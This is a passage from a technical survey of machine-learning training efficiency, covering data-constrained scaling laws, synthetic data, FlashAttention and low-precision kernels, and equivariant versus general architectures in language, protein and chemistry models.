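where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 60 million parameters and 300 million tokens gets a loss of 6.05. Suppose a new method makes training ten times cheaper. A laboratory with plenty of text can train on ten times as many tokens, which lowers the loss to 3.89. A laboratory with no more text can make the model ten times larger, but this lowers the loss only to 5.43. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 4.76, unless the laboratory uses its data more than once.

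Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a survey of language-model training, that removing one limit often exposes another. Language researchers now expect to run short of data too. Web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Most research on scarce data therefore uses text.

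### Repeating the same data

The simplest response is to train on the same data several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much each repetition is worth. Their formula for the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The constant R*, about 15, sets how quickly repeated tokens lose their value. For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, the formula gives:

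| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.0 |

A few passes over the same data are therefore almost as good as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. But no number of passes makes a corpus more useful than 16 times as much new data.

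The 2023 formula underestimates the harm of heavy repetition, because the loss it predicts never rises. Real models eventually overfit, which means they memorise the training data and get worse on new data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this. Its simplest form is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty is therefore largest for big models with little data. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula recommends 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while a fuller version of the new formula recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had the better perplexity, 17.73 against 19.34.

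R* isn't constant either. In Qin and colleagues' fit, with 20 unique tokens per parameter, repeating the data endlessly adds the equivalent of about eight more corpora for a model with 100 million parameters, but only four for one with 600 million.

### Using more compute on fixed data

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They changed the standard recipe in two ways. First, they increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking the weights at every training step. The usual setting is 0.1, but their largest models did best at 3.2. Second, they trained ensembles, groups of models that start from different random seeds and combine their predictions.

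| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The gain in the last column is how many times as much data the standard recipe would need to match each result. The lower two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models or ensembles. The best ensemble the team actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and a gain of 3.75.

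An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but distillation can transfer most of the benefit to one model. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of real and generated text. This model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained only on real text.

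They also continued training an existing language model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens had an average score of 40.6 on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2 for one model trained on 73 billion. This suggests a more than 17-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the eight copies because the larger run kept the original batch size, and a smaller batch alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. Heavy weight decay didn't help here, so even this recipe did not carry over completely from one training stage to another.

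### Does diffusion learn more from repeated text?

Text diffusion models need many times more compute to match next-token models when every token is new. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that diffusion models can do better when data are scarce. With 100 million unique tokens, their best next-token model had a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further training made such models worse. Their best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, with no sign of overfitting. Diffusion training hides different words on each pass, so the same text provides many different prediction tasks.

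The compute at which diffusion overtakes next-token prediction grew in proportion to U^2.174, where U is the amount of unique text. With ten times more unique text, diffusion therefore needs about 150 times more compute to overtake next-token prediction, which limits its advantage to small datasets and large compute budgets.

Much of diffusion's advantage also came from a weak baseline, because both kinds of model had used the standard weight decay of 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and got losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With much heavier weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. Since diffusion losses are upper bounds, the two methods were about equally good.

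Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, traced the benefit to the hidden words rather than the diffusion loss. After 120 passes over 3 billion tokens, a next-token model with randomly hidden inputs averaged 48.0 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 48.1 for the diffusion model. Ordinary dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did better, at 51.3. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding inputs in next-token models without success, so the details probably matter. Hiding words also seems to help when added to heavy weight decay. Xu and colleagues estimate that the combination is equivalent to using weight decay alone with about 1.3 times as much unique data.

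### Repeated data and new data in protein models

UniRef50, a protein database with close duplicates removed, has about 15 billion amino acids. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters on 200 billion amino acids, or about 13 passes through the database. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for text predicts that those passes would be worth about 142 billion new amino acids. But the larger masked model overfitted severely, and it still overfitted with each of the three ways the team tried of shuffling the repeated data. The larger next-token model benefited little from its size.

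So masked prediction did worse than next-token prediction on repeated proteins, although masked diffusion had done better on repeated text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a masked model memorises faster because it uses the context on both sides of a hidden token. The amount of masking may also matter, since BERT-style training usually hides only about 15 per cent of tokens, much less than diffusion does on average. Gao and colleagues found that hiding 10 per cent of the input was too little to prevent overfitting in a language model, but 30 per cent was enough.

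Cheng and colleagues used no dropout, so it is unclear whether stronger regularization would have prevented the overfitting. Adding metagenomic sequences (proteins from environmental samples) stopped it, and the models predicted unfamiliar proteins better. In a separate comparison, however, the added sequences made no difference to downstream results, so their value for practical tasks is less clear.

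*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* examines the value of new sequences over time by comparing 14 versions of the AMPLIFY model, each trained on a yearly snapshot of the UniRef100 database from 2011 to 2024. The best version's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.38 with the measured effects of mutations. Accuracy fell between the 2018 and 2021 snapshots, although the database grew by about a billion sequences. New entries were increasingly similar to old ones. Predictions tended to improve most with later snapshots for proteins that had many known relatives.

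The study concludes that the data have not reached saturation. That is plausible, but each version was trained only once, so some of the rises and falls may be due to chance.

Laboratory measurements made a bigger difference. A simple regression trained on 10 per cent of the measured mutations raised the average correlation to 0.52, and training on 80 per cent raised it to about 0.68. These results are somewhat inflated, because the training and test mutations could be at the same position in a protein.

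For β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme, the correlation for predictions made without measurements rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years the snapshots cover. A regression trained on one experiment from 2012 reached about 0.6 with any snapshot. But the later experiments used for testing covered nearly the same mutations, so this mainly shows that the experiments had similar results and is little evidence of how well a model could predict mutations that nobody had measured.

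### Substitutes for new measurements

AlphaFold 2 made up for a shortage of known structures partly through self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of experimental structures and an earlier network's most confident predictions. Random cropping and smaller samples of the sequence alignments made it harder for the new network to reproduce the earlier network's predictions. Self-distillation considerably improved accuracy in tests on 87 parts of CASP14 proteins and 2,261 other protein chains.

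A network can learn from predictions made by an identical one, which is called self-distillation. This worked in language modeling too, where a student of the same size as its teacher reached about the loss that Kim and colleagues had estimated for an infinitely large single model. One theory is that self-distillation works like a small ensemble, because the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start.

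Alignments are another substitute, because they let a model use evidence from a protein's relatives. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* describes alignment quality as a key factor in AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMSA2 searches large metagenomic databases to find more relatives. *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy* reports that predictions of how two proteins fit together became notably worse without alignments, even when the structure of each protein was known.

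Researchers can use simulation to turn existing knowledge into training examples, as TabPFN's developers did successfully with artificial tables. A physics simulator can produce as many examples as compute allows, but a model trained on them will also learn the simulator's errors. Artificial data do not always help. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that training language models on synthetic data first was no better than using the same compute to train on natural text, even when the natural text was the same 100 million tokens repeated.

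Synthetic text works better when a capable model writes it from real documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document 32 times. This had the same effect as using 1.48 times as much real data, and inserting generated explanations into the documents raised the figure to 1.80. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 4.1 percentage points higher on benchmarks with generated text than with repeated originals.

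Llama had already trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the megadocs experiment, so some of the benefit may have come from that outside data. A scientific field without such a model may gain less. The benefit may also shrink as models get larger. Qin and colleagues' formula, extrapolated well beyond their experiments, suggests that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

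Pretraining on related data is useful if those data contain relevant patterns. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, adding Python code to English text doubled the effective number of tokens, even on tests that used only natural language. In cell biology, perturbation data from another cell type helped more than data from large collections of untreated cells.

Choosing experiments well can also reduce the number needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest toxic dose among 1,024 increasing doses, and knows that at least one is toxic. Testing the middle dose and discarding half the range each time takes ten experiments, whereas testing the doses in order from the lowest could take more than a thousand. Active learning uses a model to choose experiments in a similar way, for example by selecting those for which its predictions are least certain. Real experiments are noisy and rarely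 divide the possibilities so neatly, so the reduction is usually smaller. Unlike the other substitutes, this one still needs new measurements.

### What an algorithm cannot supply

Information theory sets a limit on the other substitutes. Let Y be an unknown fact, X the available data and f(X) anything a program computes from the data alone. The data processing inequality is

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

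where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Self-distillation doesn't violate this. The student can outperform its teacher because the teacher had not extracted everything in the data. Prior knowledge can add information from outside the dataset, whether it comes from a simulator, another model or a built-in symmetry, but someone had to learn that knowledge from earlier observations or work it out from theory.

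Predicting how an antibody binds to its target comes close to this limit. Alignments of antibodies and their targets probably lack the linked mutations that reveal contacts within a single protein. If those mutations are missing, a better way of analyzing the alignments could not recover them.

Gene interactions are a simpler example. Biologists can measure untreated cells, cells with only gene A turned up and cells with only gene B turned up, but these measurements are compatible with an interaction of any size between A and B. If experiments on similar pairs of genes show that interactions are usually small, adding the separate effects is a sensible guess. That guess will be wrong if A and B are an exception. A larger model trained on the same data will probably make the same mistake, and biologists will discover it only by turning up both genes and measuring the result.

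## Do faster kernels and lower numerical precision help every domain?

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on a chip. Faster kernels and shorter number formats let a laboratory do more training in the same time, but they can't add information to a small dataset. The largest demonstrations are in language models. Other models benefit if they use the same operations and tolerate the same rounding errors, but many scientific models don't meet both conditions.

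### Why memory limits attention

A graphics processor (GPU) has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. On Nvidia's A100, the large memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The fast memory moves about 19 terabytes per second, but each of the chip's 108 processing units has only 192 kilobytes of it. Softmax does so few operations per byte that memory limits its speed, whereas multiplying large matrices takes enough operations per byte to be limited by arithmetic.

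For n tokens, standard attention writes n² scores to the large memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights and reads those again to combine the values. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided most of this traffic while computing the same result. Their kernel combines three techniques:

- **Tiling:** The kernel loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into fast memory, and computes only the scores between them.
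- **Running softmax:** It updates the softmax after each block, so it never needs all the scores at once.
- **Recomputation:** Training needs the attention weights again to work out the gradient. The kernel recomputes them from the queries and keys instead of storing them.

In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, recomputation raised the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but the amount of data moved dropped from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At 1.5 terabytes per second, moving 40.3 gigabytes alone takes about 27 milliseconds.

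### The running softmax

Softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, and programs subtract the largest score first so that the exponentials don't overflow. Both steps seem to need every score. Current versions of FlashAttention instead keep three quantities for each query: the largest score so far, m, the sum of exponentials, ℓ, and an unfinished output, O. When a block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, the update is

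m′ = max(m, largest s_j)
ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j−m′)
O′ = e^(m−m′) O + Σ e^(s_j−m′) v_j.

After the last block, the result is O/ℓ.

Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 0, with values (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then m = 1, ℓ = 1 + 0.37 = 1.37 and O = (0.37, 1.37). The second block has one score of 2, with value (1, 0). The maximum rises to 2, so the kernel multiplies the old sums by e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 before adding the new terms, which gives ℓ = 1.50 and O = (1.14, 0.50). Dividing O by ℓ gives (0.76, 0.33), the same output as ordinary softmax attention over all three scores.

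### FlashAttention-4

The mathematics of FlashAttention works on any chip, but code written for one chip may not run on another. FlashAttention-3, written for Nvidia's H100, does not run on the newer B200. The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster. In a typical block, the exponentials now take as long as the matrix products (2,048 clock cycles).

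Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, therefore computed 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials with a polynomial on other arithmetic units. They also skipped the rescaling step unless the maximum had risen substantially. Their kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71 per cent of the chip's theoretical peak. In the forward pass, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in the programming language Triton. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and are about as fast.

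Attention kernels have little idle time left to remove. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) describe a kernel that is 7.3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. They profiled one configuration and found that eliminating all remaining idle time in the matrix units would add only about 3.7 per cent. *AVO* (2026) describes AI agents that now search for faster attention kernels.

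### Numbers with fewer bits

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory, and chips can multiply more of them per second. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude and a fraction that sets its precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
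| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Apart from the sign, FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so groups of numbers share a scaling factor. For example, a block containing 0.30, 0.11, −0.04 and 0.01 can use a factor of 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 gives 6, 2.2, −0.8 and 0.2, which round to 6, 2, −1 and 0. Multiplying by 0.05 then gives 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and 0. If the block also contained 3.0, the factor would have to be 0.5, and 0.11, −0.04 and 0.01 would all become 0. Small blocks limit how many numbers such an outlier affects. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 numbers with an 8-bit factor for each block and a 32-bit factor for the whole array.

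### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Low-precision training mostly means low-precision matrix multiplication. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained with FP8 for most matrix products, but with 16 or 32 bits for token embeddings, the output layer, normalization and attention. The optimizer kept a more precise copy of the weights. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier large open-source model had used FP8 for training.

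DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the low precision of the chip's matrix units, which kept only about 14 bits when adding up products. This caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in sums of 4,096 terms, so they moved partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. In trials on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with BF16 training.

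Four-bit training needs more safeguards. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) keeps about 15 per cent of the network in higher precision, because training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits. It spreads outliers by mixing groups of 16 values. It also rounds gradients at random, so that 2.2 has an 80 per cent chance of becoming 2 and a 20 per cent chance of becoming 3, which keeps the average at 2.2.

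*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) improved this recipe. Nvidia used the original recipe for much larger models, including the one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Slightly above 1.5% at the end, compared with FP8 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Below 1.2%, compared with BF16 |
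| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | Below 0.81%, compared with BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Below 0.4% on average, compared with BF16 |

The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for its FP8 counterpart, but did worse on code (56.67 against 59.52). Nemotron 3 Ultra's figure is less direct than the others because Nvidia had no complete BF16 run to compare with. Instead, it switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. This comparison would not reveal any lasting harm from earlier 4-bit training.

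Four-bit matrix products run four to six times as fast as BF16 ones on Nvidia's recent chips, but whole training runs speed up much less. *Quartet II* (2026) reports speedups of 1.48 to 1.68 times for models with 3.3 to 11 billion parameters. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16 and 27,600 with Nvidia's standard 4-bit software. Custom kernels raised this to 37,200, but the final loss was 2.11 per cent higher than with BF16. The steps that keep 4-bit training stable also take time. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing two of them, the outlier mixing and the last 16-bit layers, made an 8-billion-parameter model run 21.2 per cent faster.

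All of these were language models. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) warns that low-precision recipes may be overfitted to the architectures and settings of well-known tasks. Short trials in a new domain would not be enough to test this, because Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens. Their 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits diverged only after 300 billion tokens.

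Even a small increase in loss can offset most of the speedup from lower precision. In Cheng and colleagues' fit for next-token protein models, 100 times more compute lowers the loss by only 12 per cent. If 4-bit arithmetic raised such a model's loss by 1 per cent, making up for it would take about 1.4 times the compute, which would cancel most of a 1.5-fold speedup.

### Different operations need different kernels

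Vision Transformers, speech transformers and protein language models mostly use standard attention, so most can use FlashAttention unchanged. The benefit depends on input length, and a 196-patch image has few attention scores. It also depends on the chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that gains are modest on older GPUs, and that FlashAttention-3's 8-bit mode doesn't work on A100-generation or earlier GPUs.

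Structure prediction uses a different operation. In the triangle attention of AlphaFold-type models, each of N tokens selects a slice of the pair representation. Every slice has its own queries, keys and values, but all slices share one N × N table, the pair bias, which the model adds to the scores:

S = QKᵀ/√d + bias.

FlashAttention's tiling still works here, but training also needs the gradient of the bias, which is a sum over all N slices. Storing every term for 768 tokens would take 768³ ≈ 453 million numbers per attention head. Other kernels avoid storing them by recomputing the attention weights three times, or by adding the terms in an order that varies from run to run.

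*TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that recomputes the weights once and adds partial sums in a fixed order. With this kernel and new ones for the other triangle update, training steps with 768 tokens in OpenFold3, an open version of AlphaFold 3, ran 1.73 times as fast as with its Triton kernels. The number of operations still grows with N³. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) describes a model that reduces the number of operations with a linear form of triangle attention. This changes what the model computes, and its developers had to write another kernel for it.

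The long convolutions in the genome models Evo and Evo 2 have no softmax and no table of attention scores, so FlashAttention doesn't help those layers. Some language models also use little attention. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Agrusa and colleagues trained, only four of the 52 layers are attention layers.

Many chemistry models use equivariant layers, whose outputs rotate when the molecule rotates. These layers combine vectors and higher-order quantities under fixed geometric rules, an operation that ordinary matrix kernels handle poorly. The models in *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) use special kernels for these layers from Nvidia's cuEquivariance library, which also includes kernels for triangle attention.

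### Where precision matters more

Simulations of atoms are sensitive to rounding. A model predicts the force on each atom, the program moves the atoms slightly, and the cycle repeats. If nothing adds or removes heat, the total energy should stay constant, but errors in the forces can make it drift. For a total energy of −5,000 electronvolts, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 32 electronvolts apart and neighbouring FP32 numbers about 0.0005. An atom's average thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.04 electronvolts, a difference that FP32 can resolve at this scale but BF16 cannot.

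However, simulations don't need full 32-bit arithmetic at every step. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* timed its models in a mode that stores 32-bit numbers but shortens their fractions for matrix products. *FACTO* (2026) describes a model that can replace 32-bit products with a three-part BF16 calculation. The paper tested how well different kinds of arithmetic preserve energy conservation in a silicon simulation lasting 500 picoseconds (500,000 steps).

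Ran and colleagues used a similar idea in protein models. BF16 rounds 1.003 to 1, but a second BF16 number can hold most of the missing 0.003. Storing this remainder for the output of triangle attention reduced errors in three of the four gradients by 28 to 47 per cent. Numerical problems can also stop training. In runs that started from the same partly trained model, OpenFold3's Triton kernels produced invalid losses within 10 updates, while an earlier build of TurboPairFormer ran for 400 updates without failing.

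### Fewer operations, faster operations and lower cost

"More efficient" can refer to three different quantities:

| Quantity | What changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | Architecture, training objective, data | Linear triangle attention |
| Operations per second | Kernel, number format, chip | FlashAttention does 13% more operations in about a sixth of the time |
| Cost | Price of chips and electricity | A chip twice as fast at 2.5 times the price makes each operation 25% more expensive |

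FlashAttention has a compute-equivalent gain slightly below 1 because it needs more arithmetic to reach the same loss. Four-bit training also has a gain below 1 because its loss is a little higher for the same number of operations. Both are still useful because they let a laboratory get more training compute from its chips. In an estimate of effective compute, this benefit belongs in the training compute, and including it in algorithmic progress as well would count it twice.

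Kernel improvements also have a limit. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71 per cent of the B200's peak speed, so no kernel performing the same operations in the same numerical format could be more than 1.4 times as fast on that chip.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one operation helps only with the share of time that operation takes. If the share is p and the operation becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

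1 / (1 − p + p/s).

| Share of time spent on attention | Attention 2 times as fast | Attention 7.6 times as fast | Attention infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.28 | 5.00 |

If attention takes 20 per cent of the time, even an infinitely fast attention kernel makes the model only 1.25 times as fast. Dao and colleagues made attention up to 7.6 times as fast in GPT-2, but they trained BERT-large, with inputs of 512 tokens, only 15 per cent faster than the previous record. The gain was small partly because the record run was already well optimised.

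The same thing happened in structure prediction. TurboPairFormer's triangle attention took 36 to 46 per cent less time than cuEquivariance's, but a whole training step took only 6 to 12 per cent less. How much a kernel speeds up one model is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will speed up another, unless both spend a similar share of their time on the operation it performs.

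## Is one general architecture replacing domain-specific designs?

The transformer is now the most widely used architecture, with versions that process text, photographs, proteins and robot movements. This wide use makes engineers more likely to write fast kernels for it. But specialised designs still lead in some sciences, and language models are moving away from the standard transformer. The clearest tests of general against specialised designs come from physics and chemistry, where researchers have compared networks with and without built-in rules about rotation.

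### The case for general methods

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that make use of computation, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in human knowledge helps if compute is fixed, but far more compute usually becomes available soon after a typical research project ends. Sutton lists space, objects and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

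Perceiver, a 2021 design from DeepMind, can accept raw pixels, sound or three-dimensional points without convolutions or patches. It can do this because 512 internal vectors attend to the input. For a small photograph, this takes about 26 million attention scores, instead of the billions needed to compare every pixel with every other. Perceiver classified photographs about as accurately as a ResNet-50, but it still needed position encodings that described the layout of the image. Gato went further by sharing one set of weights across all its tasks.

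### The case for built-in structure

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) give an argument for domain-specific designs in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. Training narrows down a set of possible functions. A general network starts with almost every function, while a network with the right symmetry built in starts with only the functions that obey it, so the second network may need less training even when data are unlimited.

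The symmetry in question is usually equivariance. A network f is equivariant to rotation if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every rotation g. Suppose a network predicts a force of (2, 0) on one atom of a molecule. If someone turns the molecule 90 degrees anticlockwise, the force should become (0, 2), while the molecule's energy should stay the same. An equivariant network always meets this condition, even when its original prediction is wrong. A general network might predict (0.1, 1.9) for the turned molecule until it has trained on enough orientations.

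Data augmentation, which here means rotating the training examples at random, is the usual way to teach a general network the symmetry. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many altered copies of an example a network would need to learn each symmetry to a resolution of 0.1 ångström:

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
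|---|---|
| Inversion (reflection through a point) | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating box 10 ångström wide | About 1 million |
| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotation comes from an atom 4 ångström from the centre. Rotation can place this atom anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångström, or about 20,000 squares with sides of 0.1 ångström. Learning rotation is feasible because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. It isn't feasible to learn that the numbering of atoms doesn't matter, and nearly all current models build that in. The debate is therefore mostly about rotation, and even "unconstrained" models have other symmetries built in.

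### Scaling tests

Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions between solid objects. Both predicted the objects' next positions from their positions at two earlier moments. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. According to the fitted formulas, the standard transformer would need about 12 times as much compute to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP.

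That gain may be much smaller in practice, because it is measured in operations rather than time. The equivariant transformer used many small operations that left the chips partly idle, and training times for models with the same FLOP count differed by up to a factor of ten. Data augmentation also removed the equivariant model's advantage on small datasets when the standard transformer trained for thousands of passes over the data.

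Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger effect for interatomic potentials. These models predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used up to 34 million molecules, and the memory of a single 40-gigabyte chip limited the size of their models. They compared four message-passing networks, in which information travels between nearby atoms. Loss fell in proportion to C^−γ, where C is training compute:

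| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Fall in loss with 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Nothing built in | 0.14 | 48% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 55% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 69% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.40 | 84% |

If these trends continued, the advantage of built-in symmetry would grow with scale, contrary to Sutton's argument. The four networks differ in other ways, so symmetry may not explain the whole effect. However, eSEN's exponent also improved when it used more detailed geometric quantities. Adding a loss term that penalized the basic network for breaking the symmetry did not change its exponent.

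Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because they were unstable in this task. But Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, giving it little more than each atom's type and coordinates. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance between them, as electrostatic forces do. At equal training compute, a 1-billion-parameter version was competitive with eSEN on some accuracy measures.

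### The leading interatomic potentials

Bigi and colleagues built a much larger unconstrained model, PET-OAM-XL, which applies a transformer to pairs of neighbouring atoms. In February 2026, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) reported that it had taken first place on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals and predicting their properties. Equivariant models have since overtaken it. These are some of the scores on Matbench Discovery in late November 2026, for models trained on the same collection of about 113 million atomic structures:

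| Rank | Model | Rotation built in | Parameters | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM | Yes | 99 million | 0.910 |
| 6 | EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM | Yes | 30 million | 0.902 |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | No | 730 million | 0.898 |
| 9 | DPA-4.1-Air-OAM | Yes | 5 million | 0.893 |
| 11 | eSEN-30M-OAM | Yes | 30 million | 0.888 |

A version of DPA-4.1 with extra training on crystal vibrations came first, with 0.913. The differences are small, so with this much data, leaving out rotation symmetry reduces accuracy only slightly. It probably increases the compute needed, though. Mirror Physics' *A new AI architecture advancing the frontier of chemical simulation*, an announcement by EquiformerV3's developers, reports that training the model took less than a third of the compute used for PET-OAM-XL. Bigi and colleagues also found that their design needed more passes through the data,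 although each pass took little compute.

PET-OAM-XL's high score is hard to reconcile with the unconstrained network's exponent of 0.14, which implies that unconstrained models fall far behind as compute grows. That network may have been a weak baseline, since it got worse with extra depth and PET-OAM-XL uses a modern transformer.

PET-OAM-XL's benchmark results are averages over many orientations, which also partly corrects for asymmetry after training. Without this averaging, small errors can matter. In one unstable form of titanium, the forces should cancel exactly because the crystal is symmetrical, but the model's slight asymmetry pushed the simulated crystal into a different structure.

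General and domain-specific architectures have borrowed from each other. *EquiformerV3* (2026) describes how its predecessors replaced the main transformer operations with equivariant versions, and *DPA4* (2026) introduces an equivariant design that uses attention and a form of RMSNorm.

### AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold

Protein models have also dropped some of their built-in structure. AlphaFold 3 replaced AlphaFold 2's rotation-respecting (equivariant) layers with a diffusion module. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariant layers and relied on data augmentation. AlphaFold 3 kept AlphaFold 2's pair representation and triangle updates.

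*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed those as well. It uses standard transformer blocks and flow matching, with up to 3 billion parameters. On 70 proteins from CASP14, its average TM-score, which measures how closely two shapes match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.720. AlphaFold 2 scored 0.845, and ESMFold, which like SimpleFold uses a protein language model in place of alignments, scored 0.701. On an easier benchmark, SimpleFold was closer to AlphaFold 2, at 0.837 against 0.863.

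SimpleFold's layers are general, but much of the knowledge about proteins is still there in other forms:

- **Training data:** The largest model trained on about 8.6 million structures predicted by other models, such as AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, and only about 160,000 from experiments. It therefore learned partly from networks that had the components it leaves out.
- **Input:** The protein language model ESM-2 supplies a vector for each amino acid. Position encodings include the typical local shape of each amino acid, calculated by a rule-based chemistry program.
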